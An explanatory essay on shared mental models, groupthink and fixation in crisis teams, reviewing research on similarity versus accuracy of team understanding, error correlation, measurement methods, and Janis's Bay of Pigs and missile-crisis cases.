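# When Teams Agree and Are Wrong: Shared Mental Models, Groupthink and Fixation in Crises

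## What it means for a team to share a wrong understanding

A shared mental model is an understanding of a task, a piece of equipment or a situation that the members of a team hold in similar form. Psychologists took up the idea around 1990, largely through work on aircrews and military units, to explain how experienced teams act together with so little talk. But a shared understanding can be wrong. A crew may agree on a mistaken diagnosis, carry out the matching response smoothly and make the emergency worse. Whether the agreement itself does any of the damage matters to anyone who prepares a group for a crisis, such as a surgical team, a flight crew, plant operators or, more recently, the companies and governments considering how they would respond together to an emergency involving AI systems.

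### Mental models, similarity and accuracy

A mental model is one person's organised understanding of how something works. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, take the usual definition from Rouse and Morris (1986), in which a mental model lets someone describe what a system is for, explain its current behaviour, and predict what it will do next.

In a hypothetical example, two operators in the control room of a chemical plant get an alarm for low pressure in a cooling line. Each has a mental model of which pumps feed the line, what tends to go wrong, and how the gauges move when it does. Each combines that model with the readings to reach a diagnosis. There are two candidates, a leak in the pipe or a failed pressure sensor, and the pipe really is leaking.

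A mental model is separate from a diagnosis. An operator can understand the line perfectly and still not look at the right gauge. *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, treats a sound model as necessary but not sufficient for "situation awareness", researchers' term for a person's grasp of what is happening at the moment.

Cannon-Bowers and Salas defined shared mental models as knowledge structures that let team members form "accurate explanations and expectations for the task", so accuracy was part of the concept from the start. Researchers tend to leave it out when they measure shared models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) point out in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* that studies usually score how much team members' models overlap, but not the content of those models. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) argue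 in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* that two people truly share awareness only if their understandings match and are correct.

That stricter usage leaves no name for a crew whose members all hold the same wrong model, since by definition such a crew has no shared model. It is clearer to use two words. Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely the models match the situation, which researchers in practice judge by comparison with experts. "Shared" then means similar, so a shared model can be wrong.

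### Why thinking alike should help

The theorists proposed that shared mental models help teammates predict one another's actions and needs. An operator who knows how her colleague reads a low-pressure alarm can predict what he will do in the next half minute and what he will need from her, and have it ready before he asks. Stout and colleagues tie this to how much time a situation leaves to discuss strategy, which may be none, a little or plenty. Teams build their common knowledge in slack periods and draw on it when there is no time to talk.

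Some early experiments fitted this account. In a study by Volpe and others, which Stout and colleagues review, pairs flew a simple flight simulation. Pairs whose members knew more about each other's roles coordinated and performed better. They did not talk more overall, but they volunteered information more often. In a command-and-control simulation, members of pairs under heavy load passed resources to partners who had not asked for them. Much of the support was weaker, since several studies never measured mental models and the researchers or later reviewers used the concept afterwards to explain the results. One experiment directly tried to give three-person air-defence teams a shared model and found no gain. Stout and colleagues answer that the experimenters probably gave team members too little knowledge in common for it to count as a test. They may be right, but that kind of reply can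 protect a theory from any null result.

Stout and colleagues require team members' knowledge to be compatible, but not identical. In their example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a navigation officer, the pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but should know when flight information is missing from the officer's scope so that he can supply it.

A shared mental model can help teammates predict each other even when it is false, as when two operators both believe that a working sensor has failed. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions on a computer combat simulation. Pairs with more similar models went on to coordinate, cooperate and communicate better, and these team processes fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance.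 This suggests that similar models help a team act together more smoothly, but whether that is good depends on what the team is doing. Mathieu and colleagues distinguished similarity from quality, writing that teammates "may share a common vision of their situation yet be wrong".

### Four crews and one alarm

Cross similarity with accuracy and the control room can hold four kinds of crew.

Suppose both operators think the alarm means a leak, and they are right. One closes the isolation valve while the other starts the backup pump, and they hardly speak. Theorists of shared mental models had this kind of crew in mind.

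Suppose instead that both think the sensor has failed, perhaps because it failed twice last winter. Their understandings match just as closely. One silences the alarm and the other calls a technician, each does what the other expects, and the line keeps emptying. An observer who judged only their teamwork would rate them as highly as the crew that found the leak.

The members of a crew can also understand a situation differently and all be wrong. For example, one operator might blame the sensor while the other makes a third diagnosis, that a maintenance team has opened a drain valve without telling anyone. Both are wrong, but they are about to do incompatible things, and as soon as they notice, at least one of them has a reason to go and look at the pipe.

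Crews whose members hold accurate but different mental models are unusual, because models that all match the truth must also match one another. But Lim and Klein stress that members may all share the same mistaken model. Among the 71 Singaporean combat teams they studied, similarity and accuracy had an average correlation of about 0.55, so a researcher who measures only similarity will pick up some of the benefit of accuracy. A crew can be accurate without being similar only when its members understand different parts of the system. For example, one operator understands the pumps, another understands the valves and sensors, and each has only a vague understanding of the rest. This can work well as long as they can talk to each other.

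Real crews often fall between these cases, with one person right and the other wrong. Saner and colleagues use Jones and Endsley's list of what can happen when two people answer the same question about a situation: both are right, one or the other is right, both are wrong with different answers, or both are wrong with the same answer. They then allow for degrees of accuracy and agreement. In their example, a situation contains seven relevant facts. One person reports seven things, of which five are true, and the other reports five, of which four are true. They share three true facts and one false belief. One of the seven facts appears in neither account. A crew can therefore share a mistake by believing the same false thing or by overlooking the same fact.

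The fatal crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in Florida in December 1972 shows how serious the shared gap can be. The crew were right that something was wrong with a landing-gear indicator light, but they became so absorbed in it that none of them noticed the autopilot had disengaged.

Crews may also be mistaken about whether they agree. In *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) distinguish the actual overlap between members' models from the members' belief that they are on the same page, and warn that questionnaires about the belief can misrepresent the overlap. Two operators may agree that a problem "looks like the usual" when one means a faulty sensor and the other a sticky valve, which leaves them as confident as a united team but without its coordination.

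### Knowledge of the plant and knowledge of the crew

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that team members need to share four models, covering the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and their teammates, including their skills and weaknesses. Mathieu and colleagues combined these into taskwork knowledge, which covers the equipment and the job, and teamwork knowledge, which covers who does what, who needs to hear what, and who is good at what. Most later work has followed them. Van Rensburg and colleagues think the merger loses something, and they add a model of timing to the original four.

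A crew can be right about its task and wrong about teamwork, or the reverse. According to Lim and Klein, a team with a shared but mistaken view of its task may work in good order towards less important goals, while a team with a shared but mistaken view of teamwork will rarely disagree about how to proceed but will proceed badly. The two operators would be making the first error if both wrongly believed a sensor had failed and each knew exactly what the other does in that case. Their good teamwork would take them through the wrong procedure faster than a clumsier crew, which might have noticed the error along the way.

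### How a crew comes to share a mistake

Crews arrive at the same wrong answer by different routes, and the difference bears on what could help them.

Pressure to agree is one way a team can settle on a wrong explanation. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when a cohesive group's desire for unanimity overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. In the control room, the senior operator announces that the sensor is at fault again. The junior operator has noticed that the pump sounds wrong but says nothing. The crew's mental models may be quite different even though no one disagrees aloud, and the junior operator already knows the fact that would correct the mistake.

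Fixation doesn't require such pressure, and it can happen to a person working alone. It means holding to one reading of a situation while evidence against it accumulates. Both operators sincerely suspect the sensor first, a fair guess given its history. When the temperature in the reactor begins to climb, they fit this to their first diagnosis by deciding that the temperature gauge must run off the same bad power supply. When a second alarm sounds, they take it as confirmation that the power supply is at fault.

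The third route is a shared source of error. The same instructor may have taught both operators that this alarm nearly always means a sensor fault, or both may be reading the same out-of-date maintenance log. Each could then reach the wrong diagnosis without hearing the other. Statisticians call errors correlated when judges tend to be wrong on the same occasions. Encouraging this crew to speak up would do little, because neither operator has any doubts.

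In an actual emergency these run together. Common training supplies the first guess, fixation protects it, and deference keeps the one doubter quiet.

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose two operators each misdiagnose 30% of alarms, and only one wrong answer is possible, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of alarms (0.3 × 0.3), both are right on 49%, and they disagree on the other 42%. If their errors are fully correlated, both are wrong on 30% of alarms, both are right on 70%, and they never disagree, even though each operator's error rate is unchanged.

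For the cases in between, write e for the error rate of each operator and r for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always fall together:

both wrong = e² + r·e(1 − e)

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

To see where these come from, score each operator 1 when wrong and 0 when right. The two scores multiply to 1 only if both are wrong. With independent errors that happens at a rate of e², and correlation adds r times the variance of a single score, which is e(1 − e). Disagreement is made up of the errors that one operator commits alone, counted for both operators. With e at 30%:

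| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance that a colleague contradicts an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 9% | 42% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows how often an operator who has misread the alarm will hear a different opinion, which could warn them of the mistake. This happens seven times in ten when errors are independent, about one time in three at a correlation of 0.5, and never at full correlation. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence as the correlation rises. When the pair agree, their diagnosis is wrong about 16% of the time if errors are independent, 25% at a correlation of 0.5, and 30% at full correlation, the same as for one operator alone.

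Disagreement can warn a crew of an error, but it helps only if the crew resolves it well. If two operators settle every disagreement by a coin toss, and their errors are independent, they are wrong on the 9% of alarms where both erred and on half of the 42% where they differed, or 30% in total. The total is the same for any correlation between their errors, including for a crew that never disagrees. If the right view prevails in eight disagreements out of ten, the independent pair is wrong on 17.4% of alarms, the half-correlated pair on 23.7%, and the fully correlated pair still on 30%. Diversity of error therefore helps a crew only if it can tell good objections from bad ones, rather than deferring to the loudest voice.

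Assuming only one possible wrong answer makes a shared mistake look slightly less harmful than it is. With three equally tempting wrong diagnoses and independent errors, the pair would still both be wrong on 9% of alarms, but they would agree on a wrong diagnosis on only 3% of alarms. On the remaining 6% they would disagree, which would not prove that either was right but would still lead someone to check.

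None of this accounts for time. A crew that argues about the sensor for two minutes loses two minutes of coolant, and if members act on different diagnoses, one may close a valve that another's plan needs open. Hardly anyone doubts that a crew that shares a wrong diagnosis does worse than one that shares the right one. The open question is whether it also does worse than a divided crew, because only then would agreement itself be doing harm. If similarity is merely useless to teams with a wrong picture, inaccurate teams should perform about equally badly whether or not their members think alike. If agreement does harm, performance among inaccurate teams should fall as similarity rises. To distinguish these possibilities, a study has to score similarity and accuracy separately and include enough teams whose members share a wrong understanding.

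## Studies that measure agreement and accuracy separately

The usual way to score a team's similarity and accuracy separately is to have the team members and an expert fill in the same long questionnaire, then compare their answers with a simple geometric calculation.

### Turning ratings into a score

The researchers first list concepts that matter for the task. Each team member then rates, alone, how closely each pair of concepts is related. Lim and Klein used 14 statements about a combat team's equipment and procedures, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and another 14 about how a team works together. Each set makes 91 pairs, so each soldier made 182 ratings on a seven-point scale.

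An algorithm called Pathfinder turns one person's ratings into a network. It treats each rating as a distance, from 1 for closely related concepts to 7 for unrelated ones. It keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. In Lim and Klein's illustration, A is 1 unit from B, B is 3 from C, and A is 5 from C. The route from A to C through B is 4 units long, shorter than the direct link, so the algorithm drops the direct link. The person seems to connect A with C only through B.

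The similarity score for two people is the number of links their networks share, divided by the number of different links that appear in either network. Lim and Klein write this as X / (T − X), where X is the number of shared links and T is the two networks' link counts added together. The score runs from 0 to 1. A team's similarity is the average score over all pairs of members. Its accuracy is the average score between each member's network and a network built from experts' ratings.

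Take the two control-room operators again, with four concepts and invented ratings:

| Pair of concepts | First operator | Second operator | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and leak | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Alarm and sensor fault | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alarm and rising temperature | 4 (dropped) | 3 | 4 (dropped) |
| Sensor fault and rising temperature | 2 | 3 | 7 (dropped) |
| Leak and rising temperature | 7 (dropped) | 7 (dropped) | 2 |
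| Leak and sensor fault | 7 (dropped) | 6 (dropped) | 6 (dropped) |

The first operator's network loses the link between the alarm and the temperature because the route through the sensor fault has a length of 1 + 2 = 3, which is shorter than the direct link's 4. The first operator then has three links and the second has four, with three in common, so their similarity is 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75. The expert's network has three links and shares two with each operator. The first operator's accuracy is 2 / (6 − 2) = 0.5, the second's is 2 / (7 − 2) = 0.4, and the team's is the mean, 0.45.

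So the operators resemble each other much more than they resemble the expert. The networks, unlike the scores, show what the mistake is. Both operators link a rising temperature to a faulty sensor and neither links it to a leak, so neither would take it as a reason to check the pipe.

Real teams score much lower than this. In Lim and Klein's sample, average similarity was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.04, for both the equipment-and-procedures model (taskwork) and the working-together model (teamwork). Average accuracy was 0.20 for taskwork and 0.18 for teamwork. The three army captains who supplied the expert ratings overlapped with one another by 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork. If each network had about 20 links, two random networks over 14 concepts would overlap by roughly 0.12. Members of a "similar" team in this research therefore share perhaps a quarter of their links,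 which is far from complete agreement.

A team's average similarity score also hides differences between its members. Lim and Klein print the scores of one eight-man team in full. Its pairs range from 0.08 to 0.53 and average 0.27, but one soldier overlaps with his teammates by only about 0.15. If he is the one who has understood the situation, the team's average won't show it.

### Seventy-one infantry teams

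When Lim and Klein began their study, laboratory work had produced mixed results on whether teams with more accurate mental models performed better. They report that Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) asked members of small teams to describe the sequence of actions each member should ideally take, and found that teams with more accurate models performed better. In the same year, Webber and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and performance.

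Lim and Klein studied teams in the Singapore Army, which had assigned conscripts at random to groups of seven or eight. Ten weeks after the teams formed, 548 soldiers and team leaders filled in the ratings. Three weeks later, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit, carrying out six tasks such as laying an ambush and evacuating the wounded, while trained assessors scored how fast and how well it worked. A strength of the study is that the researchers measured the mental models before the performance they were meant to predict.

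Teams with more similar taskwork models performed better (a correlation of 0.29), and so did teams with more accurate ones (0.42). For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 for similarity and 0.23 for accuracy. Some of this reflected differences between the three battalions, which had their own commanders, trainers and assessors. Battalion alone accounted for 29% of the variation in performance. After allowing for battalion, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained a further 19%, and similarity now had the larger weight. For teamwork models, they explained a further 10%, and similarity narrowly missed statistical significance.

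Lim and Klein also expected the benefit of similarity to grow with accuracy, but they found no such interaction for either type of model.

Based on their published coefficients, a rise of one standard deviation in similarity goes with about 0.30 more points on the seven-point performance scale for a team one standard deviation below average in taskwork accuracy. For a team one standard deviation above average, it goes with about 0.37 more. On these estimates, agreement helped the less accurate teams nearly as much as the more accurate ones. The difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.19, so the data can't rule out a difference several times as large, or one in the opposite direction.

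### Three different answers about the combination

Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models*, had 70 undergraduate teams fly a series of missions on a flight simulator in a laboratory. Sharing a teamwork model made no difference on average, but teams that shared good teamwork models coordinated and performed better than teams that shared less or had poorer models. Lim and Klein, summarising the same study, say that similar taskwork models went with better processes and performance, and that the quality of neither kind of model had a significant effect by itself.

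This result best fits the intuition that the value of agreement depends on what people agree on. It indicates that teams do best when they share a good model, but a significant interaction does not by itself show whether teams with poor models do worse when they agree.

Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues (2010), in *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, found that the accuracy and similarity of teams' mental models were associated with different kinds of success. In a simulated search and capture task with 67 three-person teams, those with more accurate models achieved more of their goals and felt that they coordinated better. Teams with more similar models showed neither advantage, but they scored higher on "viability", roughly the capacity to go on working together. Teams with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more accurate and more similar, while teams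 with more agreeable members had models that were only more similar. Some agreement may therefore come from getting along, without making a team's models more accurate, although the study found only correlations and did not manipulate agreeableness.

The same year, Resick, Murase and colleagues tested teams in conditions closer to a crisis in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*. They recruited 224 students to form 56 four-member city councils in the computer game SimCity. Each member had a different role (finance, planning, public works or social welfare) and training that the others lacked. The council's goal was to increase the city's population by making it attractive. After three rounds of decisions, a newsreader announced an earthquake on video. The researchers then loaded the same damaged city for every team so that earlier results did not carry over.

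After the earthquake, the old strategy of cutting taxes and funding services no longer worked. A council had to build power plants, clear the damaged land and build hospitals, or people would leave. Observers timed how long each council took to start each of these repairs, and the average was the measure of adaptation. After the second of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, council members rated how ten decisions related to one another. The researchers compared the resulting networks with one that three members of the research team had agreed on.

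Teams with more accurate networks adapted faster. Similarity made no significant difference on average, but accuracy was associated with much faster adaptation in teams whose members had less similar models and made almost no difference in teams whose members had very similar ones. The published coefficients predict the following differences in adaptation time, in seconds, from a team that is average on both measures. "Higher" and "lower" mean one standard deviation above and below the average, and a minus sign means faster.

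| | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower similarity | +5.6 | −4.1 |
| Higher similarity | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Among teams with poorer models, those that agreed were more than six seconds faster, against an average time of about 26 seconds. This is close to the opposite of what one would expect if agreement made wrong teams worse. Only teams with good models were slower when their members agreed, by about three seconds. Resick and colleagues conclude that teams facing a problem with several workable solutions need either accurate models or similar ones, but not necessarily both. They also suggest that after a disaster, the model held by the member with the critical information may matter more than the team's average. For example, if the public works officer knows that the power plants come first, it may not matter much that the finance officer thinks otherwise.

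This finding is tentative for several reasons. The average team had started the repairs well before anyone filled in the ratings, so members may have learned the right model by making repairs quickly. The interaction did not appear for the city's final population, where accuracy helped and similarity neither helped nor hurt. The researchers also tested six interactions (three measures of the models for each of two outcomes), and only this one was significant. With six independent tests and no real effects, at least one would come out significant about a quarter of the time.

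Of the three studies that tested whether similarity and accuracy combine, one found that agreement helps most when mental models are good, one found that it helps most when they are poor, and one found no difference. The studies used different teams and tasks, so each could be right about its own setting. Burtscher, Kolbe and colleagues (2011), in *Interactions of team mental models and monitoring behaviors predict team performance*, found that the effect of a team's mental models in simulated anaesthesia inductions depended on the team's monitoring, so a shared mistake probably does less damage in a team that keeps checking.

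### What the pooled studies can say

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, combined the results of 65 studies, giving more weight to larger ones. Unusually, it pooled similarity and accuracy separately. The figures below are average correlations, corrected for the unreliability of the measures.

| Outcome | Similarity | Accuracy |
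|---|---|---|
| Team performance, all measures | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Objective measures, such as a simulation score | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Ratings by supervisors or others | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Teamwork behaviour, such as planning and coordination | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Accuracy correlates slightly more strongly with performance than similarity does, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The estimate for similarity comes from 28 correlations and 1,852 teams, and the estimate for accuracy from 15 correlations and 872 teams. Results for similarity also vary more. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that in most settings the true correlation with performance lies between 0.05 and 0.54 for similarity, and between 0.21 and 0.47 for accuracy. Similar mental models seem to help some teams a great deal and others hardly at all, which is what one would see if their value depended on whether the team was right. Differences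 in tasks or questionnaires could produce the same spread, though.

Teams that agree more also tend to be more accurate, so each of these correlations partly reflects the other. If similarity and accuracy correlate at 0.55, as they did on average in Lim and Klein's teams, a rough correction that puts both in one equation gives similarity a weight of about 0.16 and accuracy about 0.25. Roughly half of the apparent benefit of agreement would then be due to accuracy.

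Later meta-analyses are less useful for this question. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) nearly doubled the database to 128 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.35 between team cognition and performance. Team cognition includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, which is a team's knowledge of which member knows what. The main comparison combined similarity and accuracy into one category and compared it with transactive memory. The combined category correlated with performance at 0.39 and transactive memory at 0.29, whereas the 2010 analysis had found a higher correlation for transactive memory, 0.44 against 0.32. The ranking reversed when more studies were added, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps like the one between 0.30 and 0.34.

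Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, again found a correlation of 0.35 across 107 studies and asked which kinds of team depend most on shared knowledge. The correlation was higher, for example, in teams that mixed people of different social backgrounds (0.42) and in teams that relied heavily on outsiders (0.41). The researchers argue that shared knowledge matters most where a team has little else to hold it together.

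A meta-analysis of this kind can't show how agreement affects a team that is wrong. It pools correlations between two variables at a time, so its average correlation between similarity and performance combines teams with accurate models and teams with inaccurate ones. Separating them would require the original data from each study, or at least a reported interaction between similarity and accuracy.

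### Too few teams that agree and are wrong

Even the original data might not help much, because teams that agree and are wrong are scarce. In Lim and Klein's sample, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models correlated at 0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about three of the 71 teams would fall in both the most similar third and the least accurate third, compared with about eight if the two measures were uncorrelated. Teams in the least accurate third were also not necessarily far wrong, since that third included teams whose overlap with the experts was as high as about 0.18, and the average was 0.20.

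Lim and Klein point out that highly accurate models must resemble one another, but this only applies near the top of the scale. With the overlap formula they used, two people who each score 0.9 against the expert must score at least 0.8 against each other, but two who each score 0.5 or less need not overlap at all. Real teams scored far below 0.5, so something else must have linked agreement and accuracy. Shared training and ability are likely causes, and so is carelessness. A bored conscript who fills in 182 ratings at random will match neither his teammates nor the captains, which lowers both of his team's scores. Some of the teams that look both divided and wrong may just have answered carelessly.

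Interactions are also hard to detect. Lim and Klein mention this as a possible reason for their null result, and a power calculation supports this. If the true interaction explained 2% of the variation in performance, a study with 71 teams and the other variables in their equation would detect it only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 200 teams, far more than in any study described here. Small studies will therefore miss most real interactions of modest size, and the interactions they do report will tend to be exaggerated or due to chance. The interaction in the SimCity study explained 6% of the variation in adaptation time.

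### One team, three different scores

The main purpose of the SimCity study was to compare ways of measuring mental models, and it found that the choice of method matters. Team members rated pairs of ten decisions, ranked the ten by priority, and rated the importance of each. If all three methods captured the same understanding, a team that scored high for similarity on one should score high on the others.

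Similarity on the networks correlated at 0.42 with similarity on the rankings and at 0.23 with similarity on the importance ratings, while similarity on the rankings and on the importance ratings correlated at 0.02. Accuracy on the networks was almost unrelated to accuracy on the rankings (−0.05) or the importance ratings (0.09), but those two correlated with each other at 0.37. A council could therefore count as well informed on one questionnaire and average on another, even though its members had answered both in one sitting. Only the networks predicted how fast a team adapted or how its city fared. Resick and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer networks, which record how a person's knowledge fits together. They may be right, but the networks also had the larger sample, with 56 teams against 42 for the rankings.

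The method also changes how useful agreement appears to be. In their other meta-analysis from 2010, which covered 23 studies of similarity alone, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similarity correlated with good teamwork at 0.27 when researchers used ratings of pairs and at −0.05 when they used ordinary questionnaires. For performance, questionnaires gave the higher correlation, 0.39 against 0.23. Some of these averages rest on only a handful of studies.

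None of the methods shows which of two related things causes the other, and this matters a great deal in an emergency. Lim and Klein acknowledge that their ratings record only how closely the two are related. Suppose one operator rates the alarm and the pump as closely related because a failing pump lowers the pressure and triggers the alarm. Another gives the same rating because the alarm shuts the pump down automatically. Pathfinder draws the same link for both, so they appear to agree. A wrong diagnosis is usually a false belief about a cause, so these scores may miss the kind of error that would make a crew fail.

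### Accuracy against which expert?

Often only a few experts set the standard for accuracy. The Singapore study used three captains with at least five years of service, and the SimCity study used three members of the research team who knew the game well. Using so few can be reasonable. The SimCity experts could study a game whose rules decide whether a city recovers, and their model had some independent support because teams with more accurate networks ended up with larger populations.

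The infantry teams provide weaker support, because the captains who defined the right answer and the assessors who scored the teams came from the same army. A soldier who had absorbed its doctrine would agree with the captains, and an assessor trained in the same doctrine might rate his team highly for doing things the approved way. Part of the correlation between accuracy and performance would then reflect only shared doctrine. The pooled figures are partly consistent with this concern, since accuracy correlated at 0.43 with performance as judged by raters and at 0.30 with objective results. But similarity shows a gap of about the same size, and the 0.43 comes from only four studies, with 199 teams.

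Scoring teams against a single expert model also counts every departure from it as an error, even though two good navigators may plan a route differently. Resick and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because it rules out a team that is accurate in a way the experts did not think of. In their 2005 study, Mathieu and colleagues tried to get around the problem by comparing teams with several experts whose models differed, and they used the term "quality" instead of accuracy. This allows for more than one good answer, but each must be one that an expert already holds.

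Experts can also be wrong together. The captains' overlap of 0.71 is high for this research, and it could mean that they had all learned what works or that they had all taken the same courses. If the experts share a mistake, a team that shares it will score as accurate, and the one member who has noticed it will score lower. This is unlikely to matter much for securing a road junction, which armies have practised for a long time. The problem is serious for a kind of emergency nobody has been through, because there are no relevant experts and accuracy can't be defined until the event is over.

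Researchers could avoid some of these problems by scoring predictions. People use mental models to predict what will happen next, so researchers could pause a simulation, ask each team member what the gauges will show in five minutes, and compare the answers with the actual readings. This method needs no expert and directly tests beliefs about causes. Researchers could also create teams that agree and are wrong, rather than wait for them to turn up by chance. They could give every member of some teams the same faulty manual, and give each member of other teams a manual with a different fault. All the teams would start out equally wrong, so any difference in performance would show the effect of the agreement itself.

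## Groupthink: the historical cases behind the theory

The best-known theory about groups that agree and are badly wrong grew out of a handful of historical cases. Janis's early essay *Groupthink* started from a question President John F. Kennedy asked after approving a disastrous invasion of Cuba: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity, since Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people ever to serve an American government. After reading hundreds of documents on that decision and others that had gone badly, he concluded that the pressures of belonging to a close group had impaired the members' judgment.

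### From a close group to a bad decision

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's explanation as a causal chain, based on the version he published with Leon Mann in 1977. The chain starts with the conditions that make groupthink likely. The main one is cohesion, roughly how much members value one another and their place in the group. Janis held that groupthink needs at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone is not enough. It becomes dangerous when the organisation has set the group up badly, for example when members are cut off from outsiders, the leader pushes a favourite plan, there is no settled procedure for weighing options, or members share one background and ideology. Stress adds to the danger, especially when members see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or when a recent failure, a very hard task or a moral dilemma has shaken their confidence.

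Under these conditions, members strive for agreement, which shows in eight symptoms, such as stereotyped views of the enemy and pressure on anyone who expresses doubt. The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides. It considers too few options and too few of its own goals, does not re-examine its preferred plan when new risks appear, does not reconsider the options it rejected, makes little use of experts, favours facts that suit the plan, and makes no backup plan. Janis concluded that these defects make success unlikely, though a group that decides badly can still succeed by luck.

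Janis thought that as a group grew closer, its members feared punishment less but came to strongly dislike causing disunity. This inclined each of them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposed, rather than to disagree and stay silent out of fear. People who share responsibility for a grave decision also keep up one another's morale. Believing the plan is safe calms them, and believing in their own good intentions spares them guilt.

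Janis wrote in 1989, as quoted by Aldag and Fuller, that a few symptoms are not enough to establish a full case of groupthink. He required an analyst to find practically all of them, along with the conditions that lead to them and the defects that follow.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles, backed by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed at the Bay of Pigs to begin overthrowing Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within days. Much of Janis's evidence about the meetings beforehand comes from Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff who opposed the plan. Janis illustrates seven of the eight symptoms of groupthink with examples from Kennedy's group. For the eighth, rationalisation, he uses the naval command at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam.

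| Symptom | Janis's evidence |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group assumed it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Rationalising away warnings | Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if not, another four |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator Fulbright spoke against the Cuban plan at Kennedy's invitation, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
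| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers thought Castro's air force and army were feeble and that he could not put down an uprising |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once, and did not call on Schlesinger when he polled the members |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger put strong objections in a memorandum, then raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
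| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for assent |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger not to push his objections; Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on those of three outsiders |

The link to poor decision-making is easy to see here. None of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about Castro's forces, and Rusk withheld objections from outsiders, including his own intelligence chief. The evidence on leadership is mixed. Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the plan's sponsors answer every doubt before anyone else could take it up.

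The Bay of Pigs group did not have one shared mental model of the plan. Janis reports that Kennedy, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held widely different assumptions about it, which the meetings never brought out. The advisers did share false beliefs about Castro's strength, and Janis accepts that faulty intelligence was much to blame for them. The group therefore followed two of the routes to a shared mistake, as doubters kept quiet about the plan and everyone relied on the same poor source about the enemy. Janis's theory deals mainly with the silence. A franker discussion would have corrected the beliefs about Castro's strength only if someone in the room had better information or had asked the CIA where its own came from.

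As a contrast, Janis chose the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He described the membership of the two groups as "essentially the same", but Kennedy had changed how the group worked. The group settled on a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Much of the advice Janis later gave leaders came from this group and from the planners of the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. He advised leaders to hold back their own preference at the start, divide the group and let the parts argue out their differences, and bring in outsiders to challenge the core members.

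Because nearly the same people were involved in both cases, the change in outcome is hard to attribute to their intelligence or character. But by the second case the advisers had lived through one disaster together and had good reason to distrust confident briefings, and they faced a different problem. Esser's (1998) review of research on the theory, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a reanalysis in which McCauley (1989) divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it had to make a tough military response, which he classed as groupthink, and only then compared the forms that response could take. On his analysis, the same people appear on both sides of Janis's contrast within a single crisis.

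### Do the conditions separate good decisions from bad ones?

McCauley also went through Janis's accounts and counted how many of eight proposed conditions for groupthink were present in each decision.

| Decision | Conditions present, out of 8 | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, failure to prepare | 3 | Groupthink |
| Korea, crossing into the North | 5 | Groupthink |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink |
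| Missile crisis, resort to a military response | 6 | Groupthink |
| Vietnam, escalation | 6 | Groupthink |
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | Careful |
| Missile crisis, choice of the blockade | 5 | Careful |

The Bay of Pigs and the blockade had the same number of conditions present, and Pearl Harbor had fewer than the Marshall Plan. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, so those two conditions don't distinguish the groupthink decisions from the careful ones. Aldag and Fuller report that the other six conditions were present in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 in the careful ones. Without Watergate, the groupthink figure falls to 15 of 30. McCauley still thought some conditions mattered more than others, and that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes his own plan, and members with similar backgrounds.

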